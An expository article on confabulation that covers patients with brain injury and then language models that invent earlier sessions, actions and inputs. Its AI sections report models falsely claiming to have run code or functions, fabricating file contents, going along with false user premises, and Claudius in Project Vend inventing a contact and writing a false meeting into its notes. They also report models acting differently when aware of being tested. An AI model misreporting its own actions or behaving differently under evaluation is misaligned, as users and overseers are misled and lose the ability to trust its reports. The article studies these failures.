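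The dispute over this account is mostly about anatomy. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that spontaneous confabulation also occurs in patients whose orbitofrontal cortex is intact, and that researchers have linked confabulation in general to damage in more than 20 brain regions. Schnider would reply that in every patient who acted on false ideas and had a clearly limited injury, the damage involved the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or an area directly connected with it. But the patients in the 2017 trial also acted on their confabulations, and one patient's scan showed bleeding in the right parietal lobe, while another's showed bleeding further back, around the occipital and parietal lobes. Those injuries may have disrupted connections to the orbitofrontal cortex, but Schnider's claim is hard to refute because it also covers damage to any directly connected area.

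Even if Schnider is right, he has explained only part of confabulation. Patient 9, who confabulated only when questioned, scored in the same range as the amnesic patients who did not confabulate in conversation.

### A disturbed sense of one's own time

Dalla Barba starts from a different observation, that patients who confabulate about yesterday tend to confabulate about today and tomorrow too. During a test session, his patient MB said he was looking forward to finishing because he had to go to the general store for some new clothes. He then tried to leave his hospital room, saying a taxi was waiting downstairs. Dalla Barba and La Corte think such patients have a disorder of temporal consciousness, the awareness of something as part of one's own past, present or future. They distinguish temporal consciousness from knowing consciousness, the awareness of something as a meaning or an impersonal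 fact.

Dalla Barba and La Corte give the example of a pen on a desk. Its owner can think of it as the pen she bought last week and will use this afternoon to sign a cheque, or simply as a pen. Temporal consciousness normally deals with particular things and events, and knowing consciousness with what many things or events have in common. On their view, temporal consciousness still works in confabulating patients but deals with habits instead of particular events, and the patients mistake these habits for memories of yesterday or plans for tomorrow. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides have lost temporal consciousness, so they can't remember or imagine events in their own lives, but according to Dalla Barba and La Corte they don't confabulate.

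The account predicts that patients will confabulate when asked about their own lives but not when asked about the wider world, even when both questions concern the future. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient who fits this well. TA had lasting amnesia with confabulation after an aneurysm on his right internal carotid artery burst. He confabulated about his past, where he was, the date and his own future, but not about general knowledge, and he could make sensible forecasts about the wider world. So a general difficulty with the future, or with questions that call for imagination, doesn't explain his confabulations.

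But TA is only one patient, and other explanations also fit him. People have used most of their general knowledge many times, so it may be easier to retrieve and need less checking than a memory of one evening. Schnider's account also covers confabulation about the present and future, since a patient with a faulty filter would mistake any outdated plan that came to mind for a current one. C fits Dalla Barba's account less well than TA does, because C also confabulated about personal facts. Dalla Barba and La Corte assign these facts to knowing consciousness, which is supposed to stay largely intact in these patients.

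The weakest part of the account is the claim about the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that the hippocampus generates confabulations, so it has to be at least partly preserved on one side. They cite a review of 79 cases in which no patient had hippocampal damage. TA had damage to his right hippocampus, which is consistent with the account if the left one was spared. But Schnider reports that hippocampal damage in patients who confuse reality "may also be maximal", and he rejects the idea that such damage protects anyone from confabulating. If he is right, Dalla Barba has described a real pattern in what patients say but is wrong that the hippocampus generates it.

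### Wishes and self-image

A faulty filter or a failure to check might explain why a false memory gets through, but not why the patient comes up with that particular one. Martin Conway and Aikaterini Fotopoulou think the patient's motives influence this. Amnesia leaves people without many of the memories they would normally use to build a picture of themselves, and they may fill the gaps with what they would like to be true. In support, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported in 2008 that confabulations are more pleasant than one would expect. In 2015 another group found a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

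Confabulating to fulfil a wish is different from hiding a gap out of embarrassment, because the patient needn't notice any gap. But many confabulations are not pleasant. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, point out that patients who act on their confabulations mostly think they have business meetings or family duties. A few think they have to organise the funeral of someone who is still alive, as in a case Korsakoff described in the nineteenth century. It is hard to see what wish that belief would fulfil.

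Liverani and colleagues also tested whether pleasant material interferes with the filter. Nineteen healthy people did a version of Schnider's task with 240 photographs, half of them pleasant and half neutral, while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The pleasant pictures made participants slightly slower and less accurate in both runs. But in the second run, the electrical sign of reality filtering appeared equally for pleasant and neutral pictures. The researchers concluded that the filter works the same way whether or not a memory is pleasant.

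The experiment is only indirect evidence about patients. Its participants had working filters and answered correctly more than 94% of the time in every condition, and a photograph of a stranger or a landscape has little to do with anyone's hopes for their own life. Liverani and colleagues accept that motives may still influence what patients say, which is probably the most defensible version of the motivational account. A wish may help explain which story a patient with a faulty filter or poor checking tells, but there is little evidence that wishes cause people to confabulate.

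### The 2017 treatment trial

Triviño and colleagues knew of only two published treatments before their trial, each tried on a single patient for more than 50 sessions. They wanted one short enough for a hospital stay. Their 20 patients had strokes, head injuries, aneurysms or a few other conditions. None had a history of alcohol abuse, so the trial did not include typical Korsakoff patients.

Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks. The other ten spent that time on a waiting list and were then due to have the same treatment, but five left hospital too soon to get it. The researchers at first assigned patients to the two groups in sequence. Later they put patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treated those from other towns first, so that everyone would get the treatment.

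In each session the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, words, news stories, or photographs and facts from the patient's own life. Sometimes the therapist asked the patient to imagine something. The patient recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist also asked whether the patient had seen, heard or imagined each one, and whether it had come from the therapist or the patient. Then the therapist corrected every mistake, showing the original material again as proof. The therapist told patients that giving no answer was better than guessing.

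The researchers measured the effect with three similar sessions before and after the three weeks, using different material and giving no feedback. Patients could give up to 72 correct answers, but the number of confabulations had no limit.

| Average per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting list: before | Waiting list: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
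| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients improved by giving many more correct answers, while leaving about as many items unanswered as before. The patients on the waiting list got worse, leaving fewer items unanswered and confabulating more. The researchers suspect that confabulating without systematic correction encourages more of it. When five of these patients later had the treatment, their average fell to 11.0.

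The treatment also changed how patients behaved in everyday life. Before treatment, all ten patients in the treated group acted on their confabulations, nine of them daily. Afterwards, nine had stopped and one still did so occasionally. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision. Yet the patients' memory was still very poor. Both before and after treatment, the 15 patients who eventually had it recalled about two words from a 16-word list after a long delay.

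There is much less evidence that the benefits last. The researchers followed up five of the treated patients. Three of them averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months. The researchers report that the effect persisted beyond 18 months, but they base this on one patient.

Triviño and colleagues infer from the speed of the improvement that the patients could still check their memories but weren't doing so. Three weeks would probably not have been enough to restore an ability that the injury had destroyed. They suggest that healthy people start to check when two or more possible memories compete, because the competition makes them unsure. In confabulating patients, one memory dominates too early, so they feel certain and see no reason to check. Constant correction taught them to doubt their memories. After treatment, they were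 less confident in the few confabulations that remained and more aware that their memory was bad.

This interpretation is reasonable, and it combines an early fault like the ones Schnider and the Toronto group propose with the later checks of the monitoring account, but the trial can't confirm it. The treatment combined attention training, questions about where each memory had come from and correction of mistakes, so nobody knows which part worked. The waiting-list patients also had no comparable time with a therapist. The results are a little hard to explain on Schnider's account, because correcting patients 12 items at a time should not have helped so much if they can't learn from expectations that fail. But the researchers didn't give them his recognition task, so it is unclear whether their filters recovered or the patients learned to compensate.

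### What reviewers make of the treatments

*Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022) found 11 studies of ten kinds of treatment. Most treatments reduced or ended confabulation, but most of the studies were of poor quality. Brooks searched more widely for psychological and social treatments and found 13 studies, ten of them case studies, with 132 participants in total. Confabulation often fades without treatment, so a case study can rarely show that the therapy caused an improvement. Clinicians may also be less inclined to write up a treatment that failed.

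Many of the therapists in Brooks's review taught patients to compare their memories with evidence. Seven weeks after aneurysm surgery, a 51-year-old man used a diary to check his ideas. He stopped acting on them, and the conflict with his wife ended. Three and a half years after a head injury, a 24-year-old man worked through a checklist in "Sherlock Holmes" style to separate real events from confabulated ones. Over 18 weeks he became less confused and distressed. Neither man had to regain his memory for these checks to help.

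Other therapists avoided contradicting their patients. Fotopoulou treated a 19-year-old man with a head injury whose confabulations were sometimes violent. She advised staff and relatives to be curious instead of confronting him, and explored what the stories meant to him. He became less agitated and learned to stop himself from telling the violent ones. This approach follows from her view that motives shape confabulation, but his improvement doesn't prove that view, because almost anyone might become calmer if people stopped arguing with them.

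The best evidence on Korsakoff syndrome in Brooks's review comes from a 2019 study by Rensen and colleagues. They used errorless learning, in which the therapist supplies the right information early so that the patient has little chance to practise a mistake. Patients learned two everyday tasks this way. Their provoked confabulations decreased, while those of an untreated group did not. Spontaneous confabulations did not change in either group, which fits the view that the two forms have partly different causes. The patients had lived in a nursing home for about seven years on average, so they are hard to compare with the more recently injured patients in the 2017 trial.

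Brooks gave the 2017 trial one of the higher quality scores in the review, but criticised its switch to assigning patients by where they lived and its limited, unclear follow-up. None of the 13 studies chose a treatment according to the type of confabulation the patient had, so clinicians have little evidence for matching treatment to type.

Triviño's group has since run a larger version of its trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation* lists as completed. The trial-listing site Syfrah gives a target of 57 participants and two new comparison groups, one of people with brain injuries who do not confabulate and one of healthy people. Neither group can show whether time with a therapist would help confabulating patients even without the corrections. To test that, the researchers would need to give some confabulating patients the same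 number of sessions without correcting their mistakes.

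## What do language models say about earlier sessions they cannot see?

Confabulation can be easier to check in a language model than in a patient, whose clinician usually has to ask relatives what really happened. If a chatbot has no memory store, any details it gives of an earlier session are inventions or lucky guesses, unless the user supplied them, so researchers only need to read the log. Public logs exist for 2023 and early 2024, when most assistants kept nothing from one session to the next. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from tests, many of which cover slightly different situations, such as a file the user forgot to attach.

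### Eight conversations in the WildChat logs

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot had no web access or tools, and users couldn't create accounts, so nothing carried over between sessions. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched these logs for signs that users expected something the chatbot couldn't do.

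The researchers began with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. They used language models to pick out likely cases, then read those themselves. They found 450 conversations in which the user seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked. In 221 of these, the user expected the chatbot to read a web page or other online source. The user expected it to know about an earlier session in only eight.

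Eight in 11,429 is about one in 1,400, and the true rate is probably higher. In the two-stage screening, the second model rejected about half of what the first had flagged, and nobody checked the rejects. The researchers also excluded users who mentioned an earlier conversation but pasted in the relevant part, since these users apparently knew the model couldn't see it. Programming may also be an unusual subject, because a user can paste in a half-finished script and carry on, which is harder to do with an hour-long conversation about a family quarrel.

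O'Brien and colleagues describe five of the eight conversations, and in two of those five the model corrected the user. One user had forgotten the system message they had given the model and asked for a reminder. The model explained that it kept nothing between interactions and that the user would have to supply the information again. Another user asked, "do you remember our last convo?" The model indicated that it couldn't, and the user moved on to a new task.

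A third user asked the model to redo "the previous programming problem you solved" and round the answers to dollars and cents. The model asked for more detail but didn't admit that it couldn't see the problem. The user supplied the detail, so the evasion did little harm, but it gave the user no reason to stop believing the model remembered.

The fourth user explained that their laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics. The model replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?", as if it still had the text. The researchers class this as fabricated compliance, in which a model behaves as if it had done something it couldn't do. The example is mild because the model didn't invent any details of the earlier conversation. If the user had asked where they had left off, the model would have had to either admit it couldn't see that conversation or make up a topic.

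The fifth user pasted in a script and said that they and the model had been working on it earlier. When the model described the code in general terms, the user objected that it had been giving corrections before that, and later added, "no, i gave you the script already". Pasting the script didn't solve the problem, because the user also expected the model to know what the two of them had been trying to do.

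In these five cases, the model never gave a detailed account of a conversation it couldn't see, but the logs show that models of that period sometimes left a false presupposition uncorrected. Eight conversations are far too few for a useful estimate of how often the models invented a past.

### How often the models admitted a limit

In 138 of all 450 conversations, or 31%, the model explicitly acknowledged a limit on what it could do. O'Brien and colleagues counted these with a text search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". The 31% is approximate because the search misses hints, such as a warning that a script may need adjusting, and includes refusals anywhere in a conversation, even in reply to a different request.

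The model admitted a limit in 63% of conversations where the user wanted pictures, sound or other non-text output, 36% where the user wanted code run, and 25% where the user wanted web access. The researchers suggest that the rates differ partly because a text-only model can't fake a picture but can easily fake a summary of a web page. Their labelling rules also raised the figures for pictures and running code by excluding users who seemed happy to accept a program instead.

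If the claim about faking is right, we would expect models to behave more like they do in the web-access cases when users ask about earlier sessions, since a model can describe a conversation as easily as it can summarise an article. But users are more likely to catch the mistake here, because they took part in the earlier session, whereas people often send links to pages they haven't read. A student would probably notice an invented decision about her own thesis. Users who ask because they have forgotten, like the one who wanted a reminder of the system message, are the least likely to notice.

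GPT-4, the stronger model, was not clearly more likely to admit a limit. It did so in 27% of its conversations, compared with 36% for GPT-3.5, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for users who contributed several conversations. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the 31% can't be used to estimate how often a current assistant would admit a limit.

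### False claims about what the model has just done

The same logs contain clearer examples of confabulation, in which the model gave false accounts of its own recent actions. One user asked for code and told the model to test it if it could. The model couldn't run anything, but it claimed to have tested the code on another website. In another conversation, the model said it had reviewed a file on GitHub and reported what it had supposedly found there. A third user linked to a documentation page, and the model listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page.

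Unlike in cases with a missing session, the context window here contained everything the model had done. The model had only written text, and the conversation recorded no test or website visit, so the model could have avoided the false claim by relying on the conversation alone. This suggests that a complete record of its past would not, by itself, stop a model from misreporting that past.

Some users tried to find out what had really happened. One was playing a chess-like game and asked the model to call a random function to choose a move. The model wrote that "The random function returned the number 3". It called the numbers "purely hypothetical examples" only after the user asked, several messages later, whether it had really called a function or just made them up.

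In another conversation, persistence had the opposite effect. A user repeatedly asked to see the contents of a log file, giving a file path that the model had made up earlier as a placeholder. At first the model correctly explained that it had no access to any log files and that the path was only an example. After several more requests, it produced the contents of an example log file, along with a program to read it and the program's supposed output. Labelling the file as an example was less deceptive than claiming to have opened it, but the model no longer made clear that it couldn't provide the real file the user had asked for. A test with only one request would have recorded only the honest first answer.

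Models also misled users about what would happen to a conversation. One user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, and the model replied that it had set one and would "make sure to remind you at that time". It could not contact anyone, and nothing would carry over to another session. In five conversations users apparently tried to wipe the session, usually by typing "clear". One model replied "Understood!" and offered further help. The researchers never saw a model explain that no such command existed. Some of these users may have believed the model had forgotten text that was still in its context window.

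Models newer than GPT-4 have also invented actions. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the research group Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often fabricated actions and defended the fabrications at length when users challenged it.

Newer figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.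 In these tasks, too, the model could see the record of what it had done, so the figures don't measure what it would claim about a session it couldn't see.

### Things the user never told the assistant

A closer test is to ask a model about something the user never told it. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 questions in *OP-Bench*. They started from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations that span many sessions, and treated one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model wrote plausible but false versions of the user's memories and turned them into questions. Two people checked each question, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement.

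Suppose a user told the assistant in an earlier conversation that she took a pottery class with her sister. A question in this style might ask what she and her brother made in the class. An honest assistant would correct the detail if it had access to that conversation, and would otherwise say that it has no record of any pottery class.

A language model scored each answer from 0, for going along with the false memory completely, to 1, for resisting it completely. The table shows average scores multiplied by 100. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the stored text for relevant passages and puts them in the context window. Mem0, MemU and MEMOS are more elaborate memory systems.

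| Model | No store | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MEMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 27 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 16 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 27 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 26 | 22 | 19 | 23 |

A score of 26 could mean that the model completely resisted about a quarter of the false memories and accepted the rest, or that it only partly resisted most of them. Because the averages can't distinguish these possibilities, they work better for comparing systems than for estimating how often a user would get a false answer.

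Without a memory store, a model's honest answer is the same whether the memory is true or false. The low scores in the first column therefore suggest that three of the four models tended to accept whatever the user claimed to have told them.

The same models were much better at resisting false statements about the world. In another part of the benchmark, Hu and colleagues gave them 100 questions containing factual errors. Without a store, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89 and the two Qwen models scored 92. GPT-4o-mini scored 81, much closer to its 68 on false memories. The gap probably exists because a model's weights hold general knowledge that can contradict a false fact, but nothing about a stranger's pottery class. The models seem to have agreed with false memories because they had no information that contradicted them.

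Every memory store lowered every model's score, even though a store could let the model look up what the user really said. GPT-4o-mini lost more than 40 points, ending up not far from the others. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems tended to return loosely related entries even when a question had nothing to do with the user's history, and that models attended far more to these entries than to the question. A true entry about a pottery class might then make the false question seem familiar, though the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

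A memory system can greatly improve an assistant's recall of real events without making it much better at rejecting false memories. Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on ordinary questions about what people had said in the LoCoMo conversations. A judge model gave it 78 out of 100 with MEMOS, 49 with RAG and 6 with Mem0, but its scores for resisting false memories were almost the same with all three, between 22 and 27.

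The biggest weakness of the 200 questions is that every one contains a false memory. A model that denied everything would get a perfect score, even if it also denied conversations that were in its store. GPT-4o-mini's 68 without a store may partly reflect a habit of denying, which would be harmless there because it had no records to deny. A fairer test would mix true and false memories and count false denials as errors. The models are also old or small by late 2026 standards, so the table is weak evidence about the best current assistants.

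LongMemEval (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. It has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant, and 30 of them ask about something the user never mentioned. The right response to those 30 is to abstain by saying that the history doesn't contain the information. A system that always abstained would fail the other 470, but one that invented an answer to all 30 could still score 94% overall. Because the overall score can hide this failure, judging honesty about gaps requires looking at the abstention score separately. Each of the 30 questions changes that score by more than three points.

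ConvoMem, which Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong published in 2025, is much larger, with 75,336 questions in six categories, one of which is abstention. Its main finding is about recall. On the hardest questions, which require evidence from several messages, models that could read the whole history got 70% to 82% right, while Mem0 got 30% to 45% right on histories of fewer than 150 conversations. A system that misses the answer this often especially needs to report when it has found nothing. But accuracy on these questions counts "I found nothing" and an invented answer as equally wrong, so it can't show how often the system gave each response.

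### Files that nobody attached

Some of the most relevant measurements for newer models come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains tasks, such as reading files or querying a database, that need tools the model doesn't have. In the other, a missing-context test, the prompt refers to a missing attachment or contains an unfilled placeholder. For example, a user might write "Summarise the attached contract" but attach nothing. A model fails if it makes up the missing material.

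| Model | No invention when context was missing | No invention when a tool was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 89.5% |

Mythos Preview invented something in about one in 16 of the missing-context prompts, and Opus 4.7 in about one in 12. If each model answered 500 prompts once, this two-percentage-point difference amounts to about ten answers, which could easily be chance. The difference on missing tools is larger and more likely to be real. Neither model was better on both tests, so a model that is good at noticing an absent file may still be relatively poor at noticing an absent tool.

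These results aren't comparable with the 31% from the WildChat logs, though they look much better. O'Brien and colleagues counted explicit admissions, while Anthropic counted answers that avoided invention. A reply that asked the user for more detail without admitting the gap could pass the missing-context test but would not count as an admission in the logs. Anthropic also wrote its prompts for a test, while those in the logs came from real users, some of whom kept repeating their requests.

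A model can honestly be more definite about a missing file than about a missing session. It can usually see that a file is missing, because the prompt mentions an attachment and the context window doesn't contain one. It can then safely reply, "There is no contract attached to your message." But when a user opens a new session by asking what they decided last Tuesday, nothing in the window looks wrong, because the first message of a session normally has nothing before it.

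Someone who forgot to attach a contract can attach it and try again, but someone whose earlier session is gone may have no copy of it. If the product has a searchable memory store, a model that handles a missing attachment well may still fail to search it for the session.

This makes the missing session seem harder, but models may also have had more training on it. Training text from the past few years probably contains many examples of chatbots explaining that they can't remember earlier conversations. A model could have learned to give that reply almost automatically, and might then do better on missing sessions than on missing contracts. But it might also wrongly give that reply when the record is in its context window. The missing-context results therefore don't show how often Claude would invent an earlier session, or whether the rate would be higher or lower than for files.

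In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reported a different measure, input hallucination, which it defines as inventing or seriously misrepresenting "the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". A language model acting as an investigator conducted about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1, based on about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator could write the system prompt, play the user and invent tool results. A second model then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including input hallucination. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models.

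This measure covers past user turns, meaning the user's earlier messages, so it is closer to a test of invented conversations than the missing-context test is. But Anthropic scored every session for every behaviour, including sessions where input hallucination was unlikely, so it warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and mainly useful for comparing models. The card therefore supports the claim that Mythos 5.1 invents its input less often than its predecessors did, but it doesn't give a failure rate comparable to the earlier models' 6% and 8%.

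The audit also has less coverage of very long sessions, in which software may replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. Anthropic simulates this but acknowledges the limitation. A summary can omit something the user said an hour ago, leaving a gap in the model's record of the current session. Many people may now encounter the problem this way, because models increasingly work on tasks that last for hours.

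Models may also behave differently in tests than with ordinary users. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate Anthropic analysis of its models' internal activity during these audits. The analysis found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 35% of sessions with Mythos 5.1 and 43% with its successor, Mythos 5.2. A model that recognises a missing attachment as a trap may be more careful than it would be with a hurried user. But the size of the effect on the scores is unknown because, according to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

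A model that gets better at handling missing input may not abstain more often in general. Mythos 5.1 was better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, at not inventing missing input, but when Anthropic tested it on factual questions without search, it abstained less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. It is unclear whether a question about an earlier session is more like a missing file or an unknown fact, because answering it involves both recognizing that the context window lacks a record and choosing whether to guess.

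### Invented events in deployment

Models also invent events that nobody has asked about. The best-known case comes from *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. It also had a note-taking tool, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

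On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. It later claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract in person. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

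Claudius then wrote in its notes about a meeting with the security team that never happened. According to the notes, someone there had told Claudius that it had been altered as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to staff and went back to running the shop normally. Anthropic said it wasn't clear why the episode had begun or how the model had recovered.

The imaginary meeting is more worrying than the imaginary Sarah because Claudius recorded it in its notes, which served as its memory store. A model reading them later would find what looked like a genuine record. If somebody then asked about contact with the security team, the model could report the note accurately and still be wrong. A developer who checked only whether the answer matched the store would mark it correct. To catch this kind of error, the store would have to keep what people wrote separate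 from what the model claimed about it.

This was a single episode with a model that is now well out of date, but Anthropic found a smaller example while monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1 in 2026. Someone had asked the model to count how many alerts in a row had received no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter, so the invented message changed the result of the task. Anthropic groups this with other erratic behaviour that it saw in fewer than 0.001% of responses.

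The same monitoring found rare cases of the model overstating what a user had authorised. Anthropic also thinks that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to distort a user's intentions when passing work to subagents, though changes to its own instructions may explain the difference. A subagent is another running copy of a model. It handles part of a task and may see only the instructions it receives. If those instructions are wrong about what the user said, the subagent cannot discover the mistake unless it can read the original session.

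## Why do models invent a past instead of reporting a gap?

A model asked about a session it cannot see often replies that it has no record of it. Researchers have proposed several causes of invented answers, but mostly studied other questions, such as obscure birthdays, missing documents and code that never ran. A model can also accept that an earlier session took place without describing it, as one did in the WildChat logs when it offered to continue a physics conversation. Some of the proposed causes explain this acceptance much better than they explain invented details.

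### Imitating people who were there

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. When somebody in that text asks "What did we decide on Tuesday?", the person who replies was usually there on Tuesday. People forget meetings, but they rarely write that they can't access any earlier conversation with anyone, because they are almost never in that position.

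Suppose the student's question about her thesis reaches a model that has had only this training, laid out as a message to her supervisor. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it:

P(reply | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "We" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Sorry" a probability of 0.05. If the software picks "We", then "agreed" and "to" are likely to follow. After "We agreed to", the likely continuations are things that students and supervisors agree on, such as narrowing the question or dropping a survey. The reply could have started with "Sorry, I have no record of that", but those words no longer fit after "We agreed to". The model needed no information about Tuesday because it chose each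 word by predicting how such a reply tends to go.

Anthropic's researchers saw this kind of completion in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, it answered pickleball, although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked about his sport in a chat, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Later training can therefore override the tendency to fill gaps with something plausible, at least when the question is in the usual chat format.

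A model that has begun an answer may also tend to continue it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a word puzzle that tricked the same model into spelling out "bomb" and starting to give instructions for making one. The model refused only after it had finished a grammatical sentence. The researchers traced the delay to parts of the network that promote correct grammar and consistency. A model that has written "We agreed to" probably has a similar tendency to finish the sentence, though the researchers didn't trace a case like that.

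Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to memory, because the model had to describe something it had just done. Claude added 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it falsely said it had carried the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote.

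There is also a mathematical argument that pretraining leads to invention even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a correct answer with an easier task, which is to look at a proposed answer and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can do the easier task indirectly, if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

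error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged answers) − (number of valid answers / number of wrong ones) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. For a birthday, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so the middle term is small too. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones must then produce many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and the student's decision doesn't appear in the training text at all.

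Their setup also allows for people who say "I don't know". Suppose people answer a certain kind of question with probability α and otherwise admit ignorance. A model that has learned how often people answer, but not the answer itself, will also answer with probability α. If it picks evenly among K plausible answers, then

P(false answer) = α × (1 − 1/K)

Suppose people asked about a shared meeting give an answer 95% of the time, and there are 20 equally plausible decisions about a thesis. A model that imitates these people without a record of the meeting will invent a wrong decision about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95, because 19 of the 20 decisions are wrong). A few forgetful people in the training text would not help much, because the model copies their rate of forgetting, which is unrelated to how often the model itself lacks the record.

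The argument applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the same work, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Imitation can explain where the tendency to answer instead of abstaining comes from, but companies then spend a lot of effort training it away, so something else has to explain why some of it survives.

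### Going along with the user's premise

The student's question assumes that she and the assistant discussed her thesis. A model may go along with this because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy.

Sycophancy probably comes in part from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training after pretraining. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the reward model picks up its raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A rater can't check a claim like "We settled on the two case studies," and it sounds more helpful than "I have no record of that."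 O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training made answers more convincing but not more correct. They suggest that sycophancy may lead an assistant to go along with a mistaken assumption instead of correcting it.

In an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a user's claim shaped the model's account of work it never did. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, though it can't calculate such a cosine without tools. They added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model reported a cosine of 0.8, the value needed to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's steps changed to fit. Anthropic calls this a form of motivated reasoning.

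The student's question implies that there was a decision but doesn't say what it was, so a model that was only agreeing with her could ask her to remind it. Sycophancy therefore explains why a model accepts that the session happened better than it explains why the model describes it in detail. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, includes two replies to a user who missed a fantasy story they had built with the assistant and wanted its old voice back. Claude Fable 5 replied that it had no memory of past conversations and couldn't recall the story. GPT-5.4 offered to "try to find that voice again" and did not mention whether it could see the story. Its reply went along with the user's premise but didn't invent any details of the story. A single reply from each model can't show how often either behaves this way, and the benchmark rated both replies unacceptable on its own scale.

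### An examples section that did not exist

In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) deliberately used a false presupposition. They began each prompt by telling the model to look at an "Examples" section, which did not exist, and use it for the task. They called this null-shot prompting, a play on "few-shot prompting", in which the prompt does contain examples. They compared it with a plain prompt on eight sets of questions, using six models for the main experiment.

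Many of the models tested, all commercial ones from late 2023, did better with the false instruction. Compared with a plain prompt, the chat version of Google's Gemini Pro scored 45% higher on one set of maths problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34% higher. PaLM 2, an older Google model, improved on seven of the eight sets. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 17% and 24% lower on two tests of common sense, and Gemini Pro scored 64% lower on trivia questions.

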